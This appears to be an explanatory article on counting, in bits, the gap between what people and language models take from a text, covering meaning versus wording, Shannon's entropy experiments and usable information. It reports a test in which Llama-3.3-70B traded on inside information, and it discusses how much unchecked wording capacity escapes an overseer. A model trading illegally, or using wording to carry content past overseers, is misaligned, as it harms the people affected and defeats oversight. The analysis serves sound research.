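# Measuring the information gap between human and model readings of the same text

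## What the information gap is and how it is counted in bits

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes get different information from a text than people do. The information gap is the amount of information about a stated question that one reader gets from a text, minus the amount another reader gets. Researchers count it in bits where they can. One bit is the information that settles a question with two equally likely answers.

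Developers often give one model a written request to grade another's replies. One such request is "Is the response understandable?" and another is "Is the response in the above conversation clear and easy to comprehend?" Both call for a yes or a no, and most people would use them interchangeably. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) gave five models the original request and four rewordings, for this and other grading tasks. They also asked people whether pairs of the requests called for the same work, and the average equivalence rating was 76 out of 100.

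The models' verdicts still changed with the wording. On the understandability task, agreement across the five wordings averaged 0.31 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. In a separate check, running one fixed wording five times gave 0.89, so random variation between runs explains little of the drop. People who graded under the same reworded instructions reached 0.80 across all tasks, but the comparison is loose because the researchers rescaled the human figures.

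### Four formulas

Write B for the model's output, here "yes" or "no", and p(b) for the probability of each possible output b. Entropy measures how uncertain the output is before anyone sees it:

H(B) = −Σ p(b) log₂ p(b)

A model that answers "yes" half the time has an output entropy of 1 bit. At 90% "yes" the entropy is 0.47 bits, and at 100% it is zero.

Mutual information is the average number of bits that knowing one variable gives about another. For a text T and an output B it is the drop in uncertainty about the output when one learns the text:

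I(T;B) = H(B) − H(B|T)

Here H(B|T) is the entropy that remains once the text is known, averaged over the texts. The quantity is symmetric, so it also measures how much an observer who sees only the output learns about which text went in. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) uses it to compare how much of the association between prompts and responses different models capture.

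KL divergence compares two distributions over the same outputs. It is the average cost of predicting with Q when P is true:

D(P‖Q) = Σ p(b) log₂ [p(b)/q(b)]

The order of P and Q matters. If P gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and Q gives it 0.6, then D(P‖Q) is 0.33 bits and D(Q‖P) is 0.45 bits. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits, and papers do not always state which unit they use.

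Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) removes the asymmetry by comparing both distributions with their average, R = ½(P + Q):

JSD(P,Q) = ½D(P‖R) + ½D(Q‖R) = H(R) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q)

*Jensen–Shannon Divergence (JSD)*, a documentation page for the software package infomeasure, gives both forms. The entropy form shows that JSD is a mutual information, the number of bits an output carries about which of two equally likely distributions produced it. JSD therefore never exceeds 1 bit.

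### Separating meaning from wording

Let M be the meaning class of a text, the set of texts that people judge to say the same thing for the purpose at hand. Each text belongs to one class, so M is a function of T, and anyone who has the text already has the class. Adding M to T adds no information, which means I(T;B) equals I(T,M;B). The chain rule for mutual information then splits the total:

I(T;B) = I(M;B) + I(T;B|M)

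The meaning term, I(M;B), is the number of bits of information that people's reading of the text provides about the model's behaviour. The wording term, I(T;B|M), is the number of additional bits that the text's wording provides once that reading is known. Neither term can be negative.

Suppose a meaning class holds two equally likely wordings, and a model answers "yes" to one with probability 0.9 and to the other with probability 0.6. Overall it answers "yes" with probability 0.75, and the entropy of that distribution is 0.811 bits. The entropies for the two wordings are 0.469 and 0.971 bits, which average 0.720. The difference, about 0.09 bits, is the wording term, which equals the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between the two answer distributions.

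We can now add the opposite question, again in two equally likely wordings, with "yes" probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4. Across all four texts, "yes" and "no" are equally common, so the output entropy is 1 bit. The text as a whole accounts for 0.28 bits of this. Meaning contributes 0.19 bits and wording contributes the other 0.09, or about a third of the text's influence on the answer.

With the gap at 0.09 bits, someone who saw a single answer could correctly guess which of the two equivalent wordings produced it 65% of the time, instead of 50%. Effects of this size can occur in decisions where nobody would want them. The Aithos Foundation gave seven models a simulated trading job with an opportunity to trade on inside information, then varied incidental details of the scenario. Its *Minor Wording Changes Produce Major Shifts in AI Behavior* reports that Llama-3.3-70B traded illegally in 77.3%,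 53.0%, 43.0% and 88.3% of runs under four different company names. If the four names are equally likely, the name alone gives 0.11 bits of information about whether the model will trade illegally.

The GPT and Claude models in that test refused every time, so their wording term is zero. Their meaning term on this scenario is also zero, because an output that never changes carries no information. A low wording term is therefore a good sign only when the meaning term is not also low. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) describes an experiment that tested sensitivity to both wording and meaning, and found roughly the desired pattern. Rewordings that kept the information intact stayed within a preset JSD margin in 93.8% of cases in one set of results and 100% in the other. When the experimenters withheld relevant evidence, the model's error,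 also measured in JSD, rose by 0.173 and 0.200.

### How the count can go wrong

Most models choose their words partly at random, so two answers can differ even when the prompt's wording is the same. In the worked example, this randomness accounts for 0.72 of the 0.81 bits of output entropy. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) calls the part due to rewording paraphrase uncertainty and the part due to randomness sampling uncertainty. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same kind of split, into a mutual-information term and the remaining entropy.

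Leaving out the split can badly inflate a result. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave eight models summaries of clinical trials and asked questions in positive and negative form, such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?" The conclusions agreed in 72.0% of pairs. But when the researchers asked the positive question twice, agreement was only 76.2%. The framing effect is real, but it is only about four percentage points. Attributing the whole 28% disagreement to framing would overstate the effect nearly sevenfold.

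The setting that controls randomness also changes the answer. If the model always gives its most probable reply, the 0.9 and 0.6 wordings both yield "yes" every time and the wording term falls to zero. Wordings at 0.51 and 0.49 would then differ by a full bit, though under ordinary sampling they differ by less than a thousandth of one. Removing randomness does make the bookkeeping simple, since any variation that is left comes from wording. Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, put five wordings of a trivia question about a Lloyd Webber musical to a model in this way, grouped the answers by meaning and got an entropy of 0.72. That is what a four-to-one split gives in bits. (The match with the 0.72 above is an accident.)

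Small samples bias the estimate upward. If two wordings have identical rates of "yes" and an experimenter collects ten answers to each, chance differences alone produce an estimate of about 0.04 bits on average. With so few answers, a measured 0.09 bits would be weak evidence of a real difference.

The wording term also depends on what one counts as the output. *FramingQA* (2026) gives the example of a model that answers "Yes" to both "Is this a courts question?" and "This is not a courts question, correct?" The term is zero if one counts words, because the answers are identical, but a full bit if one counts verdicts, because they contradict each other. With free text, counting words can instead overstate the term, because a reply that repeats the request's vocabulary looks sensitive to wording even when its substance stays the same. So the experimenter has to translate outputs into what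 they assert before computing anything.

Averages can also hide changes in individual answers. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 mostly older models. On a set of factual questions, one small model's accuracy was exactly the same on the original wordings as by majority vote across rewordings. Yet the two disagreed on 23% of the questions, with gains and losses cancelling out. More reassuringly, *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reports no statistically reliable shift in four models' overall rates of a particular choice across 262 reworded prompts. This is decent evidence that rewording did not push those models in one direction, but it doesn't show how many individual answers flipped.

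### Contained, extractable and used

The phrase "the information in a text" can refer to three different quantities, and arguments about models often slide between them.

A text contains everything that a reader with unlimited time and computing power could learn from it about a given question. For example, the product of two large prime numbers contains both primes. What is extractable depends on the reader. Few people could recover those primes, and no present computer could if the numbers were large enough. Usable information, covered in its own section below, measures in bits what a reader with given limits can extract. What a reader uses is narrower still, because it includes only the information that affects behaviour. I(T;B) and both of its terms measure use.

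The gap in the opening example is purely one of use. Anyone who can read can easily extract the difference in wording between the two grading requests, but it doesn't affect people's grading much. In a gap in extraction, a model can detect a property of the text that people cannot, however hard they look. People can decide to pay attention to a difference they have been ignoring, but paying more attention would not close a gap in extraction.

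Models can also have information they don't use. Faghih and colleagues tested models on several wordings of each question. In some cases, the share of questions a model answered correctly in at least one wording was 30 percentage points higher than its accuracy on the original wording. The knowledge missing from the wrong answers is in the model rather than in the question, so this is related to the distinction but not an instance of it. Some correct answers may be lucky because the model gets several tries, but luck probably doesn't explain the whole difference when the questions have open-ended answers. A wrong answer to one wording is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the information.

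### Which way the gap runs, and equivalent for whom

Wording affects people's answers too. Subasic and colleagues cite an earlier study in which rewording the guidelines for a labelling task lowered agreement between annotators from 0.81 to 0.72, although the annotators confirmed that the task was the same. If A stands for people's answers, the gap in the use of wording is therefore I(T;B|M) − I(T;A|M), where the human term, I(T;A|M), is small but not zero.

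The gap can also be negative, meaning that people get more from the text than the model does. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) asked people and models to rate the morality of short scenarios, then changed a word or so to alter the meaning. People rated closing the elevator door on an elderly neighbor −2.36 and closing it on an elderly mosquito +1.22. GPT-4o-mini, a small model for its time, rated them −3.47 and −3.28. When cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" became "to shave him", people's ratings rose from −2.94 to +0.48, while the model's rose only from −3.90 to −3.82. Here the shortfall is in the meaning term. The same model can react to differences that people ignore and also miss differences that people react to.

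All of this depends on where people draw the boundaries of a meaning class, which depends on their purpose. Two requests may be equivalent to someone sorting office tasks but different to a lawyer. Narrower classes move bits from the wording term to the meaning term. If each text is its own class, the wording term is zero by definition. An equivalence score of 76 out of 100 leaves some room for differences in meaning. Subasic and colleagues suggest that "clear and easy to comprehend" hints at a higher standard than "understandable". If so, a model that grades more strictly under that wording is responding to a real difference in meaning. They also found that agreement was no better between more similar wordings, which is evidence against the idea that models track fine differences in meaning. But all of their wordings scored between 0.92 and 0.95 on the similarity measure, a range so narrow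 that the test could easily have missed a relationship.

*When Stability Fails* (2026) shows the same difficulty in a task that asks a model to prioritize genes. Two prompts that differed slightly in emphasis each gave very stable results over repeated runs, but the results differed between the prompts. Someone has to decide whether the difference in emphasis counts as meaning or wording, because no calculation can settle it. A reported wording term is therefore hard to interpret without a description of who sorted the texts and what they were told to sort them by.

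### Why overseers care

People who oversee AI systems do much of that work by writing instructions and test questions in ordinary language. If the wording term is above zero, they control the system less precisely than they think, and a safety test run in a single wording measures the effect of the wording along with the model. Newer systems still have this problem. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, put moral dilemmas to ten frontier models in 23 configurations, asking in some versions whether the model approved of an action and in others whether it opposed it. Every configuration showed at least one measurable bias from the form of the question, such as the answer word or the order of the options, though the size and kind varied a lot.

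Overseers also read what models write, including explanations and the reasoning a model writes before its answer, and here the human may be the one who misreads. *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (Kejriwal, 2026) reports that chatbots use "likely" for a probability of about 80%, while people take it to mean about 65%. If events that a chatbot calls likely do happen 80% of the time, a person who assumes 65% loses 0.08 bits per forecast, as measured by KL divergence. That loss is modest, and a table of definitions would fix it, but nobody has such a table for a page of reasoning.

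Developers inspect training text by eye before a model learns from it, but the model may learn from information in the text that people can't extract.

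## How much of a text's information is wording rather than meaning

A model's output can't depend on more bits of wording than the text contains. The wording term I(T;B|M) therefore never exceeds H(T|M), the entropy that remains in a text once its meaning class is fixed. The same ceiling applies to the gap, because people's own use of wording only reduces it. And since a text determines its meaning class, the ceiling is a simple subtraction:

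H(T|M) = H(T) − H(M)

Suppose an email matters to its reader only because it approves or refuses a request. Its meaning then amounts to at most 1 bit. English carries about 1 bit per character, an estimate that first came from experiments in which people guessed letters. If the email is 100 characters long, about 99 of its roughly 100 bits are therefore wording.

### Guessing and betting on letters

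Claude Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) describes the original guessing game. The subject guesses the first letter of an unfamiliar passage until the answer is right, then moves on to the next letter with the text so far in view. The 27 possible symbols are the letters and the space. In one run of 102 symbols, the first guess was right 79 times and the second guess 8 times.

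The experimenter writes down only the number of guesses each letter took. An exact copy of the subject, given this list of numbers, would make the same guesses and could recover the whole passage. The list therefore contains the same information as the text, and its entropy is easier to estimate because most of the entries are 1. If q_i is the share of letters that took i guesses, the entropy per letter, F, lies between two bounds:

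Σ i(q_i − q_{i+1}) log₂ i ≤ F ≤ −Σ q_i log₂ q_i

Guess counts give a range for the entropy because different letter probabilities can produce the same counts. Suppose a subject gets 90% of letters on the first guess and 10% on the second. If 80% of the letters were certain and the other 20% were coin tosses between two candidates, the entropy is 0.2 bits per letter. If every letter was a 90–10 split, it is 0.47 bits.

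Shannon used samples from a biography of Thomas Jefferson. With no preceding letters, his bounds on the entropy were 3.19 and 4.03 bits per letter. With about 100 preceding letters, they were 0.6 and 1.3. The proof of the lower bound assumes a perfect guesser, but Shannon thought other errors more than compensated for this. The computer scientist Mahoney tested the bounds on a simple letter model whose entropy could be calculated, and found the true value about two-thirds of the way from the lower bound to the upper. For Shannon's 100-letter bounds, that would be 1.06 bits per letter. Mahoney argues that real English would lie a little lower in the range.

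Shannon's only subject was his wife, according to Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2019) in *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment*. They repeated the game online with 683 people and nearly 173,000 predictions, and extrapolated the upper bound to unlimited context. The bound was about 1.41 bits using all the sessions and 1.22 using the thousand best. Selecting sessions by score also selects easy sentences and lucky guesses, so 1.22 may be somewhat low. Samples of 100 sessions, comparable to Shannon's, gave estimates from 1.12 to 1.47 bits, which were too low on average because small samples miss rare events.

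In 1978 Cover and King replaced the guesses with bets. A player divides a stake among the 27 symbols. Money on the right symbol pays 27 for 1, the rest is lost, and the player bets the proceeds on the next letter. Tune (2013), in *Information Theory*, a set of lecture slides, gives the estimate after n letters, for a player who started with 1 unit and now has S:

Entropy per letter ≈ log₂ 27 − (1/n) log₂ S

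A player who knows nothing and spreads the money evenly never gains or loses, so the estimate stays at log₂ 27, or 4.75 bits. A player who always has half the money on the right letter multiplies the total by 13.5 each time, so the estimate is exactly 1 bit.

The bets show how confident the player was, so the result is a single number instead of a range. It is still an upper bound, since bad betting raises it. According to Ren and colleagues, twelve players who bet on the Jefferson biography scored between 1.29 and 1.90 bits, and two who bet on a longer passage from another book scored 1.26 and 1.30. Later summaries of the experiment differ slightly. Tune gives 1.34 bits for the Jefferson text, Teahan and Cleary (1996), in *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models*, give 1.25, and Kontoyiannis gives a range of 1.25 to 1.35.

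### A model's code length

A language model plays the betting version automatically. Before each token (a word or piece of a word) it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. If the token that actually comes next had probability p, its code length is −log₂ p bits. A token with a probability of one quarter costs 2 bits. Averaged over a large amount of text, the code length is

L = H(P) + D(P‖Q)

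where P is the true distribution of the text and Q is the model's. KL divergence can't be negative, so L is an upper bound on the entropy. A better model tightens the bound without changing anything about the text.

Ren and colleagues cite a 2019 model that reached 1.08 bits per character, below their human figure, on Wikipedia text reduced to Shannon's 27 symbols. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, tested four more recent models on web pages. With 100 characters of context, the code lengths were within Shannon's range of 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character. The agreement is only rough, because these texts used 93 symbols, including capitals, digits and punctuation. The code lengths kept falling as the context grew to about 10,000 characters. Scheibner and colleagues infer that, if this gain came only from identifying a property of the whole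 document, such as its topic, less than half a bit per character would remain once that property was known. Code lengths for poems were longer and seemed to level off, so the characters in a poem are harder to predict than those in a web page.

Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, went further, using models of up to 70 billion parameters and 500 documents each from a collection of old books and a collection of scientific papers. They measured how well each model predicted the next 32 tokens as they gave it more of the preceding text. As the context grew from 16 tokens to about 100 kilobytes, the length of a short novel, the models' uncertainty fell by 1.3 to 1.5 bits per token, or about a third of a bit per character. It kept falling throughout this range, though by their fitted exponents each doubling of the context reduced it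 only about four-fifths as much as the doubling before.

At every context length, the models' actual code length exceeded the length expected from their own probabilities by 0 to 4%, so they weren't just becoming overconfident. Much of what looks like free choice in a sentence is therefore predictable from text many pages earlier, and a long document leaves less room for wording per character than a short one.

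### People and models at the same game

In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022), 60 people guessed the next token in web text and were right 29% of the time. GPT-3, a 2020 model, was right 56% of the time on the same data, and a model about a thousandth of its size beat every player. Practice didn't help much. Seven people who each made over 500 guesses, which took roughly five hours, scored between 26% and 32%. Part of the gap comes from the odd way models split words into tokens, and the gap shrank considerably when the researchers counted only whole-word tokens. These models are weak by present standards, so the gap is presumably wider today.

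A count of right guesses ignores how confident the guesser was, and people's confidence is hard to measure. Nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens. When Ren and colleagues asked people to bet among only 27 symbols, most gave up before the end.

Shlegeris and colleagues found a way around this. They showed people two candidate tokens, one real and one generated by a small model, and asked how likely each was to be the real one. The answers give ratios of probabilities. If h(x) is a person's probability for token x, then

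h(y) = 1 / Σ_x [h(x)/h(y)]

and a few well-chosen comparisons can stand in for the whole sum. By this measure people did worse than GPT-2 small, a model from 2019. But some players found the scoring rule confusing, they could choose only from 11 fixed probabilities, and the test covered just 120 contexts. The researchers themselves think that part of the result reflects people being bad at stating probabilities, as opposed to being bad at predicting text.

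Researchers can estimate human probabilities without asking for them by having many people complete the same sentence and counting their answers, which psychologists call a cloze test. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) compared such counts for 3,085 sentences with the probabilities from Pythia, a family of small open models. People predicted these answers better than the models did. Words that three-quarters of people gave got a probability of only about 0.25 from the model, so such a word carries 0.4 bits under the human distribution and 2 bits under the model's. Larger Pythia models matched people better. People are evidently good at predicting other people's answers to short sentences, which is a narrower task than predicting the text of a web page.

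Cloze counts are also coarse. With 40 to 90 answers per word, a word that one reader in a thousand would expect usually gets a count of zero. In *Clozing the Gap*, Nair and Oh (2026) tested how much this matters by using both kinds of probability to predict how long people take to read each word. GPT-2's probabilities did better than cloze counts on four of six measures. When Nair and Oh drew only as many samples from GPT-2 as there were human answers, its advantage disappeared. Some of the models' apparent superiority therefore comes from finer data.

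They also merged words of similar meaning, such as "couch" and "sofa", into groups with a single probability. That made GPT-2's predictions of reading times worse, which might mean that readers' expectations distinguish between synonyms. This is weak evidence, though, because in the main analysis they sorted GPT-2's whole vocabulary into 80 groups of roughly 600 tokens each, far broader than sets of synonyms.

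### What a better prediction score shows

A prediction score measures how well a reader predicts the next word before seeing it. Afterward, the person and the model have both seen the word. If the person predicted it less well, they were more surprised by it and in that sense got more bits from it. So a model's shorter code length doesn't mean that people miss something in the text.

When predicting what comes next, the model gets more out of the earlier text than a human reader does, or brings more to it. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, attribute this mainly to memory. Models train on as many as 15 trillion words, while a typical English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million by the age of 12. A model is therefore more likely than most readers to predict Tupelo as Elvis Presley's birthplace. Models also keep the whole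 preceding text available, so they can predict the return of a minor character whom a reader has forgotten.

Up to a point, models that predicted text better also fitted human reading times better, but in studies from about 2022 on, the better predictors fitted them worse. For example, a sentence like "The old man the boat" (in which "man" is the verb) slows people down badly, but current models predict only mild difficulty.

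Shlegeris and colleagues conclude that someone studying a model should expect it to have more knowledge of the text than they do. That seems right for predicting the next token, but it doesn't follow that the model would do better on every other question about the text, since a reader can follow an argument without being able to guess its next word.

### Sampling answers and grouping them

Prediction gives H(T) but not H(M). For that, someone has to sort texts by meaning. The usual method is semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023 and Farquhar and colleagues developed in 2024 as a way to detect answers that a model has made up. It applies to a model's answers to a single question:

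1. Sample many answers.
2. For each pair, ask a judge, usually another model, whether the first answer entails the second and the second entails the first.
3. Put two answers in the same group only if both are true.
4. Add up the probability of each group and compute the entropy of the groups.

*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) describes two ways to do the fourth step. One adds up the probabilities the model gave to the answers in each group. The other counts the answers in each group, which also works for models whose probabilities aren't available.

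Suppose someone asks a model when a parcel will arrive, and the model has ten equally likely answers, all worded differently. Their entropy is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. Eight give Tuesday and two give Thursday, so grouping them by meaning yields probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and an entropy of 0.72 bits. The remaining 2.60 bits come from wording. Averaging the entropy within each group gives the same result, since picking one of eight strings takes 3 bits and one of two takes 1 bit, and 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.60.

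Counting sampled answers can underestimate H(T). Ten samples give at most 3.32 bits, even if each answer is a page long and the model could have written billions of others. For long answers, it is better to estimate H(T) from the answers' average code length under the model that produced them. Sampling can also miss rare meanings, which makes the estimate of H(M) too small and the wording share too large.

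### Who does the grouping

Now suppose that four of the eight Tuesday answers say "Tuesday morning". This entails "Tuesday", but "Tuesday" doesn't entail "Tuesday morning", so the strict two-way test splits the group. The same ten strings give different results depending on what the person or model doing the grouping cares about:

| Rule for "same meaning" | Group sizes | Meaning (bits) | Wording (bits) |
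|---|---|---|---|
| Identical strings only | ten groups of 1 | 3.32 | 0 |
| Strict two-way entailment | 4, 4, 2 | 1.52 | 1.80 |
| Same day | 8, 2 | 0.72 | 2.60 |
| Same week | 10 | 0 | 3.32 |

Published methods differ in this way. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) uses strict entailment in both directions. *VISTA* (2026), an audit of models that take images as well as text, tells its judge to ignore differences in wording and level of detail, which would group all eight Tuesday answers together. *A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025) suggests treating two answers as equivalent, for some purposes, if a model gives them the same score.

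The sorting procedure also matters because judges aren't always consistent, and may match A with B and B with C but not A with C. *VISTA* links every matching pair, which puts all three in one group. *Propaganda AI* (2025) compares later answers with the first one that has no group yet, so the result depends on the order. Starting from A leaves C on its own, while starting from B groups all three. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) asks several versions of a model how probable it is that answers are equivalent, then uses the lowest probability to produce a finer grouping and the highest to produce a coarser one. Reporting both groupings is a sensible way to show how much of the result depends on the judge.

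Automated judges agree with people fairly well, but the difference is too large to ignore. *SePer* (2025) reports that an entailment model agreed with human judgments of equivalence much more closely than word matching did. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size*, three grouping methods scored between 0.60 and 0.89 against a human rater's groups, on measures where 1 is perfect agreement.

These errors matter more here than in detecting made-up answers, because meaning classes are supposed to follow people's judgments. If a model separates two texts that people would equate, it counts bits of wording as meaning, and those are the bits an overseer is looking for. A variant called kernel language entropy avoids sharp boundaries by using degrees of similarity, but the subtraction H(T) − H(M) only works when each text belongs to exactly one group.

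### Room for wording

An overseer who checks only a text's meaning leaves H(T|M) bits unchecked. In the parcel example, that is 2.60 bits, enough to choose among about six alternatives. A page of 2,000 characters holds 1,000 bits even at half a bit per character. If its meaning took up 900 of them, the remaining 100 could still distinguish 2¹⁰⁰ wordings. In ordinary prose, this upper limit on what the wording could carry beyond the meaning is so high that it rules out very little.

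The amount of information in a text's wording doesn't determine how much of it a model uses. A yes-or-no answer can reflect at most 1 bit of it, however long the prompt. In the Aithos Foundation's trading test, the wording could vary by the same amount for every model, but the company name influenced Llama-3.3-70B and not the GPT or Claude models.

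## Usable information: counting bits for a particular reader

Suppose an army intercepts encrypted orders that it can't read. By Shannon's definition, they contain as much information about the enemy's plans as the originals do, because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. To the army they are useless. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use a case like this to argue for a count of information that depends on the reader. (Computing power doesn't defeat every cipher. A one-time pad, which uses a random key as long as the message, leaves no information for anyone who lacks the key.)

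### What a limited reader can predict

In this framework a reader is a rule that turns a text into probabilities for the possible answers to a question. Write X for the text, Y for the right answer and V for the class of rules available to the reader, such as everything a given model could learn to do. For a rule f, f[x](y) is the probability it gives to answer y after reading text x, and f[∅](y) is the probability it gives without the text. The reader's uncertainty without and with the text is

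H_V(Y) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[∅](y)

H_V(Y|X) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[x](y)

Both are code lengths like those in the previous section, except that the reader now predicts an answer about the text instead of its next word. Taking the minimum gives the class credit for its best rule. Usable information, also known as V-information, is the reduction in uncertainty:

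I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

If the text is in French and every rule in V can handle only English, the usable information is zero. If V contains every possible rule, usable information equals mutual information. Most useful classes lie in between. With a certain set of linear rules, usable information is proportional to the R² of a regression (the share of variance explained). The probes in a later section are restricted readers of this kind, applied to a model's activations.

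The arrow matters because usable information, unlike mutual information, depends on direction. The two large primes from the earlier example give a computer a lot of usable information about their product, because it can easily multiply them, but the product gives it almost none about the primes.

Xu and colleagues impose one condition on V, which they call optional ignorance. If some rule in V can make a particular prediction, V must also contain a rule that makes that prediction whatever the text says. A reader can then always disregard the text, so having the text can't make the best average prediction worse, and usable information is never negative. Many machine learning models meet the condition, because setting some of their weights to zero makes them ignore the input. It is less clear whether people meet it, since a person can't always disregard what they have just read.

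Giving a reader a larger class of rules never raises its uncertainty, with or without the text. But it doesn't always increase usable information, because a more capable reader may also predict the answer better without the text. Usable information measures how much the text improves a reader's predictions, which can differ a lot from how well the reader predicts with the text.

### Why processing can help

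In Shannon's theory, no processing of a text can increase the information it contains about something else. If t is any function applied to the text, then I(t(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y), a result known as the data processing inequality. Usable information doesn't obey it. If t is decryption and V is a class of ordinary language-processing rules, then

I_V(t(X)→Y) > I_V(X→Y) ≈ 0

Decryption does work that the reader couldn't do, and translating a contract or explaining its clauses in plain language can help a limited reader in the same way. Xu and colleagues point out that this also explains why machine learning systems benefit from turning raw pixels into more abstract features, even though the features can't contain more Shannon information about the image's label than the pixels do.

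The earlier split between meaning and wording assumed that someone who has a text gains nothing from also learning its meaning class. A limited reader may gain a lot, just as a summary can help someone understand a statute. So for usable information, the meaning and wording terms don't necessarily add up to what the reader gets from the text alone.

Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information, which is notoriously hard to estimate for complex data such as long texts. One popular estimator of mutual information can't return more than the logarithm of the number of examples it handles at once, or 8 bits for 256 examples. For usable information, Xu and colleagues prove a limit on the estimation error that tightens with more data and loosens as the class of rules becomes more complex. For a class of linear rules, halving that limit takes four times as much data. The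 limit applies only to the class the researcher chose, so it guarantees nothing about what a different reader could extract.

### One text at a time

Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, give a procedure that also works for individual texts:

1. Fine-tune (train further) one copy of a model on texts paired with the right answers. Call it g′.
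2. Fine-tune a second copy on the same answers, with an empty string in place of every text. This copy, g, can learn only how common each answer is.
3. For each new text x with right answer y, compute the pointwise V-information, PVI(x→y) = log₂ g′[x](y) − log₂ g[∅](y).
4. Average these values to estimate I_V(X→Y).

The average can't be negative in theory, but the value for a single text can. A negative value means the model gave the right answer a lower probability with the text than without it, though the model may still get the answer right. For example, if "no" is the right answer 90% of the time and a text whose right answer is "no" lowers the model's probability of "no" to 0.7, the value is −0.36 bits, although "no" remains the model's best guess.

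In a set of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical, the lowest value was −4.6 bits, for "Wash you!", which was labeled ungrammatical. Reading the sentence made the model's probability for that label about 25 times smaller. Some values this low come from wrong labels, so Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest using them to find mistakes in a dataset.

The texts in step 3 have to be new to the model, and the training in step 1 has to stop early enough. When Ethayarajh and colleagues trained four models for ten passes through a dataset of sentence pairs, the estimates on new texts peaked early and were lowest after the tenth pass, while accuracy had barely declined. The probability the models gave to correct answers began to fall long before their predictions became wrong. Training for too long therefore makes the texts appear to contain less usable information than they do.

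Both copies of the model learned from the whole dataset, so the average value for a subset measures how easy those texts are for a reader who expects the full mixture, not the usable information of that subset. "That was great!" can have a different value among restaurant reviews than among film reviews.

The same method can locate the information within a text. An experimenter keeps only one attribute of each text, or removes it, and repeats the calculation. In a popular dataset for detecting hate speech, 50 potentially offensive words contained most of the usable information about the label for BERT, a language model from 2018. A person who read the posts and agreed with the labels could easily assume that the model was responding to the overall meaning of each post.

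Fine-tuning large models is expensive, and people outside the company that owns a model often can't do it. In *Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023) replaced fine-tuning with two prompts, one containing a few example texts with answers and the other containing only the answers. The results depended somewhat on which examples they used. Values from different sets of examples had a median correlation of 0.71, but in 23% of cases the correlation was below 0.3.

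Lu and colleagues also checked whether texts that are hard for a model are hard for people. They measured difficulty for people by how often five annotators chose the same label. This correlated only weakly with the original, fine-tuned values, at 0.32 on one dataset and 0.34 on another. On the second dataset, Ethayarajh and colleagues had found correlations above 0.80 between different models. The texts that are hard for one model seem to be hard for other models too, but different texts seem to be hard for people. However, five votes are a coarse measure of difficulty, which would lower the correlation even if the same texts were hard for both people and models. The models were also small by current standards. In any case, a model's usable information is a poor substitute for measuring what people get from the text.

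### People as the reader

V can in principle be a class of people, but nobody can search all the ways a person might read a text and pick the best, so an experiment measures how its participants happened to read it. This usually underestimates what people could extract with training, incentives or more time. There are three common ways to measure what participants extract.

An experimenter can ask people for probabilities and score the answers with the formula used for models. This gives bits directly, but the score then includes any difficulty people have in expressing their beliefs as numbers, as it did in the token-guessing experiment by Shlegeris and colleagues. The formula also penalizes overconfidence severely. Anyone who gives the right answer a probability of zero has an infinite code length, so the experimenter has to limit the scale, and the choice of limit affects the result.

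Forced choices avoid asking readers for probabilities. The reader sees two texts, only one of which has some property, and picks the one that has it. If readers judge each text separately and pick the one that seems more likely to have the property, their success rate equals the AUC of those judgments. A general tendency to say "yes" can't affect the result. But the experimenter no longer learns how confident the readers were. Suppose a reader has to say which of two equally likely labels a text has, and is right 60% of the time. If every answer was a weak hunch, the reader got 0.03 bits per text. If the reader was certain about a fifth of the texts and guessed at random on the rest, it was 0.2 bits, about seven times as much. Forced choices between two texts also tend to overstate how well a reader would do in practice, because an overseer usually sees a text without a contrasting one beside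 it.

Task accuracy, the share of questions that people answer correctly, suits open-ended questions such as maths problems. But it doesn't record how confident people are, and it depends on how common each answer is. If 90% of the answers are "no", a reader who always says "no" is right 90% of the time without learning anything from the texts. The experimenter therefore also has to measure accuracy without the text.

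The experimenter should score both readers with the same method, whichever one that is. Scoring a model on its probabilities and people on their choices would overstate the gap, because only the model's score would include credit for confidence.

Take one text and a question with two possible answers. Without the text, the model and the person both give the right answer a probability of 0.5. After reading it, the model gives 0.8 and the person 0.6. The pointwise values are

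model: log₂(0.8/0.5) = 0.68 bits

person: log₂(0.6/0.5) = 0.26 bits

so the information gap on this item is about 0.42 bits. Because the starting probabilities are equal, they cancel, and the gap is just log₂(0.8/0.6).

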